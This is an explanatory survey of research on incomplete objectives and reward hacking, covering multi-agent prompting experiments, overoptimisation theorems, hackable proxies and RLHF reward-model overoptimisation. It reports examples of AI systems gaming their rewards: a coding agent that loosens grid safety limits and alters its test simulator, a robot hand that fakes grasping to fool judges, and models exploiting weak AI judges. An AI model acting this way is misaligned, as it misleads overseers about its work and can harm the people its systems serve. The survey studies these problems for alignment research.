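Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tested the three mechanisms by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for lists of papers. Each prompt asked for up to 20 papers on one or more topics, joined by "and" or "or", and could also name topics to exclude, joined the same way. The same model then judged from each title which topics the paper belonged to. An output's numbers are the shares of its papers assigned to each topic, averaged over 30 trials per prompt. A program merged two lists by keeping either all their titles or only the titles they had in common.

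The researchers then searched all possible prompts in the format for the one whose list was closest to the merged list. They measured distance by adding up the differences across topics.

In the test of support expansion, the prompts could mention only computer science theory and economics. The merged list averaged 0.43 for complexity theory, 0.47 for macroeconomics and 0.04 for mechanism design. The closest single prompt gave 0.74, 0.00 and 0.07, which leaves out macroeconomics. The 95% confidence interval for the distance between the two results was 0.63 to 1.02.

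However, a single copy of the model produced a balanced list when a prompt named the two narrow topics directly, so the obstacle in this case was the designer's vocabulary rather than the model's ability.

The prompt format was also very restrictive. With two topics, only six prompts include at least one of them, and none can specify proportions. A real designer might ask for ten papers on computer science theory and ten on economics. When GPT-4o-mini received these two broad topics separately, about three quarters of each list was on the wanted narrow topic, so the designer's prompt might well have matched the merged list with one copy of the model. The experiment shows only that merging beats six simple prompts, and other prompts about the broad topics might still work.

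The test of binding set contraction merged two lists by taking their overlap. One list covered natural language processing and excluded computer vision, and the other covered computer vision and excluded natural language processing. The judge assigned 87% of the merged list to deep learning and none to the other four topics, which included older language and vision methods. The closest single prompt gave 83% deep learning and 11% older language methods. The distance was between 0.07 and 0.35. Again, naming the narrow topics worked at least as well as merging. A prompt that asked for deep learning and excluded the other four topics gave 96% deep learning.

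For feasibility expansion, the topics were blockchain, cryptography and distributed systems, and the prompts could name all three. One prompt asked for blockchain or cryptography without distributed systems, and the other for blockchain or distributed systems without cryptography. In their overlap, the average share of papers was 0.67 for blockchain, 0.00 for cryptography and 0.22 for distributed systems. The closest single prompt gave the same shares for blockchain and cryptography but 0.39 for distributed systems. The distance was between 0.07 and 0.39. This format allows 29 prompts that include at least one topic. None matched the merged list, which is some evidence of a limit on the model, but other wordings might have succeeded.

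### Repeats with newer models

The researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini. The table gives approximate averages for support expansion. GPT-5.4 ran at the same temperature as GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Merged list | Closest single prompt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | (0.43, 0.47, 0.04) | (0.74, 0.00, 0.07) | 0.63 to 1.02 |
| GPT-5-mini | (0.45, 0.44, 0.15) | (0.42, 0.18, 0.40) | 0.32 to 0.83 |
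| GPT-5.4 | (0.44, 0.48, 0.05) | (0.33, 0.41, 0.18) | 0.12 to 0.52 |

Support expansion appeared with every model. The newer models' failures also fit the theory better. Their closest single prompts covered both wanted topics but also produced a good deal of mechanism design, which counts towards both broad topics. Merging had a smaller advantage with GPT-5.4.

The results for intersection are less convincing than the paper's summary suggests. The paper reports feasibility expansion for GPT-5.4, and the model's merged list differs from every single-prompt list. But at the original temperature, about 90% of the merged list was on distributed systems, compared with about 72% for the closest single prompt. With GPT-4o-mini, merging reduced that share. In the deep learning test, GPT-5.4's merged list scored only about 0.33 on deep learning and zero on everything else. An empty list counts as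 zero on every topic, so many of the overlaps were probably empty.

GPT-5-mini's lists had no titles in common in the deep learning test, even after the researchers changed the prompts. In the blockchain test, its merged list scored 5% or less on every topic, which suggests that most overlaps were empty there too. When the researchers merged lists from two different models, support expansion worked for all three pairs, but feasibility expansion failed for two because the lists didn't overlap. Keeping only identical titles is a poor substitute for the formal intersection, which compares amounts of each topic.

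### Different agents under one reward

Merging relies on giving identical agents different rewards. *Multiagent Evaluation Mechanisms* (Alon, Dobson and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, where different agents all face the same reward. It extends Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example to students who benefit from studying and cheating in different ways but must, for fairness, all be graded under one scheme.

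In their main example, one student can add 4 to the test mark and *p* to the homework mark by spending all their effort on studying, or add 9 to the homework mark by cheating. For a second student, the two marks are the other way round. The teacher could make either student study by grading that student only on the mark that cheating doesn't raise. Whether one scheme works for both depends on *p*:

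- When *p* is 6, equal weights work, because studying earns 10 and cheating earns 9.
- When *p* is 4, no linear scheme works, but grading on the lower of the two marks does, since cheating never raises it.
- When *p* is 1, no monotone scheme works. The first student gets marks of (4, 1) by studying and (2, 5) by splitting the effort between studying and cheating. The second gets (1, 4) by studying. To stop the first student cheating, the scheme must grade (4, 1) at least as highly as (2, 5), and therefore above (1, 4). To stop the second, it must grade (1, 4) above (4, 1).

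By the same reasoning, a linear scheme works when *p* is at least 5, only a nonlinear scheme works when *p* is at least 4 but less than 5, and no scheme works when *p* is below 4.

Alon and colleagues generalise this using imitation. One agent can imitate another if, using some unwanted actions, it can match or beat the other's honest work on every feature. The reward must then score the imitator's honest work at least as high as the other agent's. A suitable reward exists unless these requirements form a loop in which at least one agent can strictly beat the next on every feature. If the designer wants a specific plan from every agent, an algorithm can efficiently check whether such a reward exists. Finding a monotone reward that works for as many agents as possible is NP-complete, even with a small fixed number of features, but the same problem for linear rewards is tractable when the number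 of features is fixed.

A designer doesn't owe fairness to copies of a language model, so they can give each copy its own reward and avoid these conflicts. The conflicts could return if the designer sent the same prompt to several different models, since a prompt that works well for one model might lead another to take a shortcut.

### Evidence from multi-agent systems

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan leave open whether practical multi-agent systems benefit from the mechanisms they describe. Recent studies compare such systems with single models but don't measure which outputs a single prompt can elicit, so they test the theory only indirectly.

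Many of the comparisons use questions with one right answer. Such a question already specifies what the designer wants, so support expansion can add little. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require several linked facts. When the single agent and each multi-agent system had the same total number of reasoning tokens, the single agent matched or beat the others at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. They explain this by noting that a message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from.

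Many reported gains from multi-agent systems come from using more computation than the single model they are compared with. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 comparisons where a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model. Each comparison also included a model that answered several times, and in 53 of them the multi-agent system did no better than the repeated answers.

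Search tasks are more like the reading list, because a good answer combines material from several places. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026) describes how copies of a search agent tend to follow the same path because their first queries are similar. It reports average gains of five to seven points from varying those queries, with no extra computation. This is the closest practical counterpart to support expansion, since the copies share a model and differ only in their first queries.

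*Argus* (2026) describes a system that sends each searcher after a separate piece of evidence. The system beat a basic search agent by 5.5 points with one searcher and 12.7 with eight. Eight searchers do more work than one, which may explain part of the difference. *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026) controls for this by comparing three searches of 10 steps with one of 30. The three shorter searches did better on all three databases, although random variation between the searches may have helped as much as any division of labour.

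In *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a lead agent and its helpers share one model with 4 billion parameters. On a test of broad information gathering, they performed about as well as a single agent using DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The small model was trained specifically to work this way, so combining outputs alone doesn't explain the result.

Stronger models seem to gain less from working in groups. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that coordination helps less once a single agent performs well, and that errors spread more in systems without a central check. The smaller advantage of merging with GPT-5.4 fits this pattern, though one reading-list task is weak evidence.

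A language model may become less accurate as its context grows, which is a reason to divide long tasks that the formal model leaves out. The formal model's limits concern an output's proportions, but this one concerns size, so adding outputs can overcome it. If a language model can reliably process only ten records at a time, two copies can process twenty. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of agents at reconciling a ledger one transaction at a time. Each agent in the chain handled five steps and passed on a summary. From separate measurements of how accuracy fell with context and how much each summary lost, they predicted that the chain would overtake the single agent at 10 steps. The chain outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the only lengths they tested.

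## Optimising an incomplete objective without limit

In most of the examples so far, an incomplete reward leads an agent to leave something out, as when the reading list lacks macroeconomics or the student doesn't study. An agent that acts on the world can also take away things people already have, and it may take more the longer it pursues an incomplete objective.

### Gaps in contracts and gaps in rewards

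A reward function resembles an incomplete contract, but law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts. In a 1917 American case, *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, a fashion designer had given a businessman the exclusive right to market her endorsements in return for half the profits. The contract did not expressly oblige him to do any work. The court held that he had implicitly promised to make reasonable efforts, because the deal made no sense otherwise.

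*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) describes the general American rule that when a contract omits a term essential to deciding the parties' rights, the court supplies one that is reasonable in the circumstances. Related doctrines add a duty of good faith and certain warranties. Some gaps are deliberate. Parties who can't agree on precise wording may write "best efforts" and put off the disagreement.

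A reward function gives every output a score, so unlike a contract, it has no gaps in the legal sense, and there is no court to supply what the designer left out. If a designer forgets to include the well-being of a website's users, the agent gets the same score however much it harms them, so the omission has the same effect as telling the agent to ignore their well-being.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that fill gaps as people do, by connecting an incomplete instruction to the surrounding laws and customs. Language models already do this to some extent, since they often meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. But even in contract law, according to *Generative Gap Filling*, the best modern accounts do not establish how reliably a reader can work out a missing term from a contract's text.

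### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when nothing supplies what an incomplete objective leaves out. They describe the world by a list of attributes *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), and the human's utility *U*(*s*) rises with every one of them. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible. *C* also rises with every attribute, so once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value *b*ᵢ.

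The human gives the agent a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. Starting from the present state, the agent changes the world gradually, stays within the feasible states, and brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the agent behaves.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly to loosen the constraint, then increase the proxy's value by raising an attribute that the proxy counts.

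This need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer rewards only revenue and engagement.

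The table follows one possible path, with invented starting values and a floor of zero. The attributes are in the order above.

| Stage | Attributes | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Later | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| End | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. Once overall utility peaks, each further gain in the proxy removes more utility than it adds. The last stage is the most wasteful, since the proxy rises by only 0.14 while diversity and well-being each fall by a full unit.

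In this example, the final utility under any weighted sum of the attributes is 20 times the cosine of the angle between the proxy's weights and the true ones, the same measure of distortion as before. A proxy that counts only revenue gives a final utility of 10. A proxy that counts any three of the attributes gives about 17.3, which is higher than the starting utility even though the agent never stops optimising. An incomplete objective can therefore be worth optimising fully when the floor is high enough.

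### What makes the loss unlimited

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the proxy includes. One condition is that, for every level of utility, the feasible states that provide at least that much must not extend indefinitely in any direction. An agent that keeps pushing the world in one direction must therefore eventually reach a point that is either infeasible or below that level of utility.

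The other condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of utility, however bad, a low enough floor would let the agent push the human's utility below that level.

The proof starts with the set of feasible states that give the human at least a chosen utility *u*. The first condition guarantees that one state has the highest proxy score in this set. From that state, the agent can lower an omitted attribute a little and raise one that the proxy includes, as long as the floor permits it. The new state has a higher proxy score, so it must lie outside the set and give the human less than *u*. An agent that keeps approaching the highest possible proxy score must therefore leave the set.

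If the constraint limited the sum of the four attributes to 16, rather than the sum of their squares, the first condition would fail. The agent could keep moving units from well-being to revenue, and utility would stay at 16. Overoptimisation does harm when trades that start out worthwhile become bad ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this using an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained from raising the attribute divided by the amount of the shared resource used. Their simplest sufficient condition includes the requirement that each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually approaches zero. This can happen because people get less from each extra unit or because each extra unit uses more resources.

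The second condition matters just as much. If the floors are fixed, the loss is bounded, because utility cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its floor. Under the theorem, losses can be unlimited only if the floors can fall without limit.

The recommendation example does not meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that it does. The constraint squares the attributes, so pushing one below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them. The agent therefore has no reason to go below zero, and the final utility is at least 10 for every proxy.

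A small change makes the loss unlimited. Suppose that diversity and well-being can become negative, because a system can divide a community as well as neglect it, and that each unit below zero frees one unit of the limit of 100. If neither can fall below −14, the agent ends at (8, 8, −14, −14), where utility is −12. If neither can fall below −50, it ends at (10, 10, −50, −50), where utility is −80, although the designer's proxy has risen from 16 to 20. The harm from an incomplete objective therefore depends heavily on how much the agent can damage the things the objective omits, and on whether that damage frees anything the agent can use.

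### Keeping the omitted attributes fixed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first lets the agent's objective depend on the full state of the world, so that the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. Because the proxy is then the true utility with those attributes held constant, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

This guarantee prevents harm but may also prevent improvement. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being start at 7 each and use up 98 of the 100 units. If the agent has to preserve them, revenue and engagement are already as high as they can be.

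It is also hard to tell an agent to preserve things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to approximate such an instruction by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that making these penalties reliable will remain difficult.

### Revising the proxy

The second remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, this doesn't help, because in the worst case the agent destroys a large amount of an attribute the proxy omits, for a tiny gain in the proxy, before the human can respond. The only safe choice is therefore to switch the agent off at once.

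Theorem 3 assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it never lowers an omitted attribute more than it needs to. The human should then include in the proxy the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state. Near that state, any gain in this proxy also raises true utility, because the agent moves resources from things that matter less at the margin to things that matter more. As the state changes, the human recalculates the sensitivities and updates the proxy. The agent must move slowly relative to these updates and must not interfere with them.

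For the recommendation system, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive attributes at the start, so the designer's initial proxy was the right one. It eventually did harm because the designer left the agent running. If the agent takes equally from diversity and well-being, the four sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the designer should switch the agent off at that point.

The two remedies work best together. If the agent holds everything else fixed and the human always names the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges to the best possible state, provided the trade-offs are smooth and have diminishing returns. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the human could name revenue and diversity. The agent would set both to 5, giving (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. Naming engagement and well-being next gives (5, 5, 5, 5) and the maximum utility of 20.

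Both remedies require the human to know how much each omitted attribute matters to decide whether to include it. The model thus restricts what the human can put into the proxy at one time, but not what the human knows. If the human left out well-being because nobody could measure it, revising the proxy every week would not reveal that well-being was falling.

### Errors other than omission

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives everyday examples of proxies, such as test scores for education and step counts for health. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth considers the 2021 model insightful but thinks it covers too few kinds of proxy. A proxy could depend on every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility.

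Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy that rises with every attribute can also fail, because it may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Their Theorem 6.1 concerns states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the set of feasible states is bounded, then for each of these states, some proxy that rises with every attribute will lead a strong enough optimiser to a utility no higher than that state's. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI agent optimises a proxy that includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

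In the recommendation example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others leads to a utility of about 10.3, compared with 14.1 for a proxy that ignores diversity and well-being. Including more attributes therefore does not guarantee a better result if the weights are badly wrong.

A proxy can also be accurate almost everywhere and still give its highest score to a terrible outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. Their proxy matches human values for the other three settings but scores the crash highest. A network with 20 switches has over a million settings, and one wrong value is still enough to rank a crash first. Cross and colleagues show only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and they expect most natural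 proxies that pass a strict accuracy test to be fairly safe.

Designers may also reward something that is only a means to an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can collect a large reward at its final goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives the agent a twentieth of that reward for each step it spends at an intermediate goal, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever.

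### Proxies that can never mislead

These results raise the question of whether any proxy is safe no matter how the agent raises it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher on the proxy and the second scores higher on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, no change of policy can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

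Their first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the value of each room in that order.

| True values | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes: the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen alone |

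A simplified reward can therefore be safe, but only if the details it ignores are small enough compared with the ones it includes.

Even the two safe cases are safe only if the robot always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random whether to clean, the first proxy becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets 0.5 from both the proxy and the true reward. One that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the higher true reward.

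Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation, since it is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action there. If we plot policies as points with these frequencies as coordinates, policies that earn equal reward lie on parallel flat surfaces. When two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces either cross or are parallel with the rewards increasing in opposite directions. In both cases, a small change in policy can raise one reward and lower the other.

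This argument requires only a small region of policies in which the agent can move in every direction, so it still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy does exist if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones. They start from the true reward and gradually change it towards one that reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. The pair must tie before its ranking reverses, and a reward function that produces a tie without reversing any ranking is unhackable.

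*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on a single line. Along a line, a reward can only rise in one direction, rise in the other or stay constant, so a non-constant proxy either matches the true ranking or reverses it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is almost certain to be hackable if we treat it as a proxy for human values in general. They recommend testing a policy trained on such a reward before relying on it.

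A reward can be hackable without ever being hacked, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. Under it, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change. That policy is not a concern, because a robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies to fewer situations, but in those it shows that the agent will do harm, not just that it could.

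*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the reference policy does. If the recommendation system's starting state serves as the reference policy, optimising two attributes lowers the true reward from 16 to 14.1, but optimising three does not lower it.

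### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* how much information a proxy must contain to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A designer can use such a reward without knowing how to do the task, for example by rewarding a cure for cancer. But the agent may find a method that the designer would never have allowed.

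The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. A catastrophe is defined by comparing this agent with two others. One acts without any information, like a robot controlled by an untrained network, which would probably fall over and lie there. The other is fully capable but optimises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the results of these two agents, so it is worse than useless but harmless behaviour.

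One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after noticing them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

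Theorem 1 of this paper gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must carry about the designer's preferences:

bits ≥ *D*(*v*, *w*) / *p*

Here *v* is the safety threshold and *w* is roughly the value of optimising an unrelated reward. The number *p* is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D*(*v*, *w*) measures how far apart the two values are:

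*D*(*v*, *w*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*w*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))

Dividing by *p* accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the proxy has to identify about a million of them for one to be attainable on average.

In a simple version of the model, every outcome is worth either 1 or 0, and *w* is the share worth 1. If that share is 1%, *p* is one in a million and the threshold is 0.5, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons, which a large company could collect. If only one outcome in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ were worth 1, the minimum would rise to about 500 million comparisons.

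Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent, estimating that a full description of one outcome might take terabytes and multiplying this by millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on the information needed to find some safe outcome, which is much less than a full description if safe outcomes are common. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about ten bits are enough to pick one out. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

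The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. Real reward models generalise, so a second theorem groups similar outcomes and assumes the agent knows that all the outcomes in a group have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because a group is no easier to attain than its members. This follows from their assumption that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If instead a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the agent could attain at least one of them 63% of the time. The minimum would then fall from 2.3 million bits to under four. Real environments presumably lie between these extremes.

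### Where the two theories agree and differ

Both theories imply that a fixed, imperfect objective can do good when an agent pursues it in moderation and serious harm when the agent pursues it to the limit, but they give different reasons. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy omits something valuable that competes for a shared resource. In the 2026 model, which has no attributes or shared resource, a proxy fails because it carries too little information to single out good outcomes among a huge number of possible ones.

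The earlier theorem also applies to every incomplete proxy, while the later one concerns averages over possible preferences and environments. If the floors are low enough, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxies fail no matter how precisely they describe the attributes they include. Under the 2026 theorem, a detailed but imperfect proxy could still be safe, although passing the minimum doesn't guarantee this. The 2026 theorem also limits every reward to between −1 and 1, so losses are bounded.

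Marklund and colleagues argue that the earlier work describes scenarios in which reward hacking could be catastrophic but does not make clear whether a designer could easily avoid them. They conclude that avoiding them would take too much information, but this conclusion is only as convincing as their assumptions about rarity and generalisation.

### Limiting the agent

The 2026 paper's first remedy is to limit the agent's capabilities. In Theorem 3, the agent maximises λ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. A small λ keeps the agent close to those policies. If some of them might in fact be better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy and λ let the agent do better than any uninformed policy.

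This result, named Goldilocks' law, explains how the recommendation system could gain from a crude proxy as long as the agent stopped early enough. But the theorem only shows that a suitable λ exists, and a designer who picks too large a λ may still cause a catastrophe. KL penalties and early stopping are the usual ways to apply such limits to language models, and the next section covers what happens to the true reward as training relaxes them.

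Skalse et al. and Cross et al. both suggest quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor designed. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring actions, such as the top 1%, instead of always taking the one with the highest score. It is therefore less likely to pick the rare action that scores highly only because the proxy is wrong. All these limits also rule out some excellent actions, so they reduce the agent's usefulness as well as the risk.

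Marklund and colleagues hope to avoid this trade-off by letting the agent keep learning what people want. The designer can comment on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and pick up evidence of people's preferences from its surroundings. This resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, except that the agent helps find out what the proxy lacks. The 2026 paper contains no proof of when this approach would prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier model, revising the proxy helps only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond, which becomes harder to ensure as agents become more capable.

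## Training language models against a learned reward

Developers mostly use KL penalties and early stopping in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. They collect people's judgements of sample answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read, but its scores only predict what people would think.

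### From judgements to a score

The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score *s*. Under the standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*)))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

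A developer can use the scores in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model as it is, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of

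log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically and large if the trained model often writes things the reference model would hardly ever write.

The score is a proxy partly because judges make mistakes. The reward model also has to extrapolate from a limited set of comparisons, and optimisation favours the answers that the reward model overrates.

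### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring the damage requires the true reward as well as the proxy, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores.

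The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score as a function of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model:

- best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors overtake them. Each method has its own α and β. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak.

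| Method | *d* at the peak | Gold score at the peak | *d* where the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | α/2β | α²/4β | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | exp(α/β − 1) | β exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

Best-of-*n* therefore loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times its own. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

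The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows slowly, from 5.9 at *n* = 1,000 to 10 at *n* = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge". The top answer out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a lower gold score. Results for single questions are noisy, however, and the top answer out of 30,000 had a slightly higher gold score than "A sponge".

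Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

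The curves also suggest that collecting fresh judgements during training would help. If a developer replaces the reward model *k* times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the predicted gold score rises by β*d* log *k*. Replacing the reward model this way is a version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's advice to keep revising the proxy, though Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

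Some methods train a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score, so overoptimization still occurs without a reward model.

The gold model's labels were also correct by definition, so the 2022 experiment leaves out the mistakes human judges make. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

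### How much data the optimisation needs

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely optimise given the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution, and the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the allowed KL divergence. The developer should therefore let *K* grow with log *M*. Beyond that point, only more data helps, and it helps very slowly. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion only about doubles the upper limit on the gain.

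The test of the formula used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score followed √log *M* with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Log *M* fit almost as well for that proxy, at 0.990, and slightly better than √log *M* when the labels were noisy. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*, but they are weaker evidence for √log *M* in particular.

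The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Its proxy is the average true reward of each answer given the data, so raising the average proxy score always raises the average true reward by the same amount. The losses in Gao and colleagues' experiment must come from reward models that don't match this average.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and let an AI judge decide which ones an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others, with three frontier models from different companies as the reference.

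Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three reference models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

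A more accurate judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were rated 1.07 points more complete but 2.91 less concise and 0.85 less accurate.

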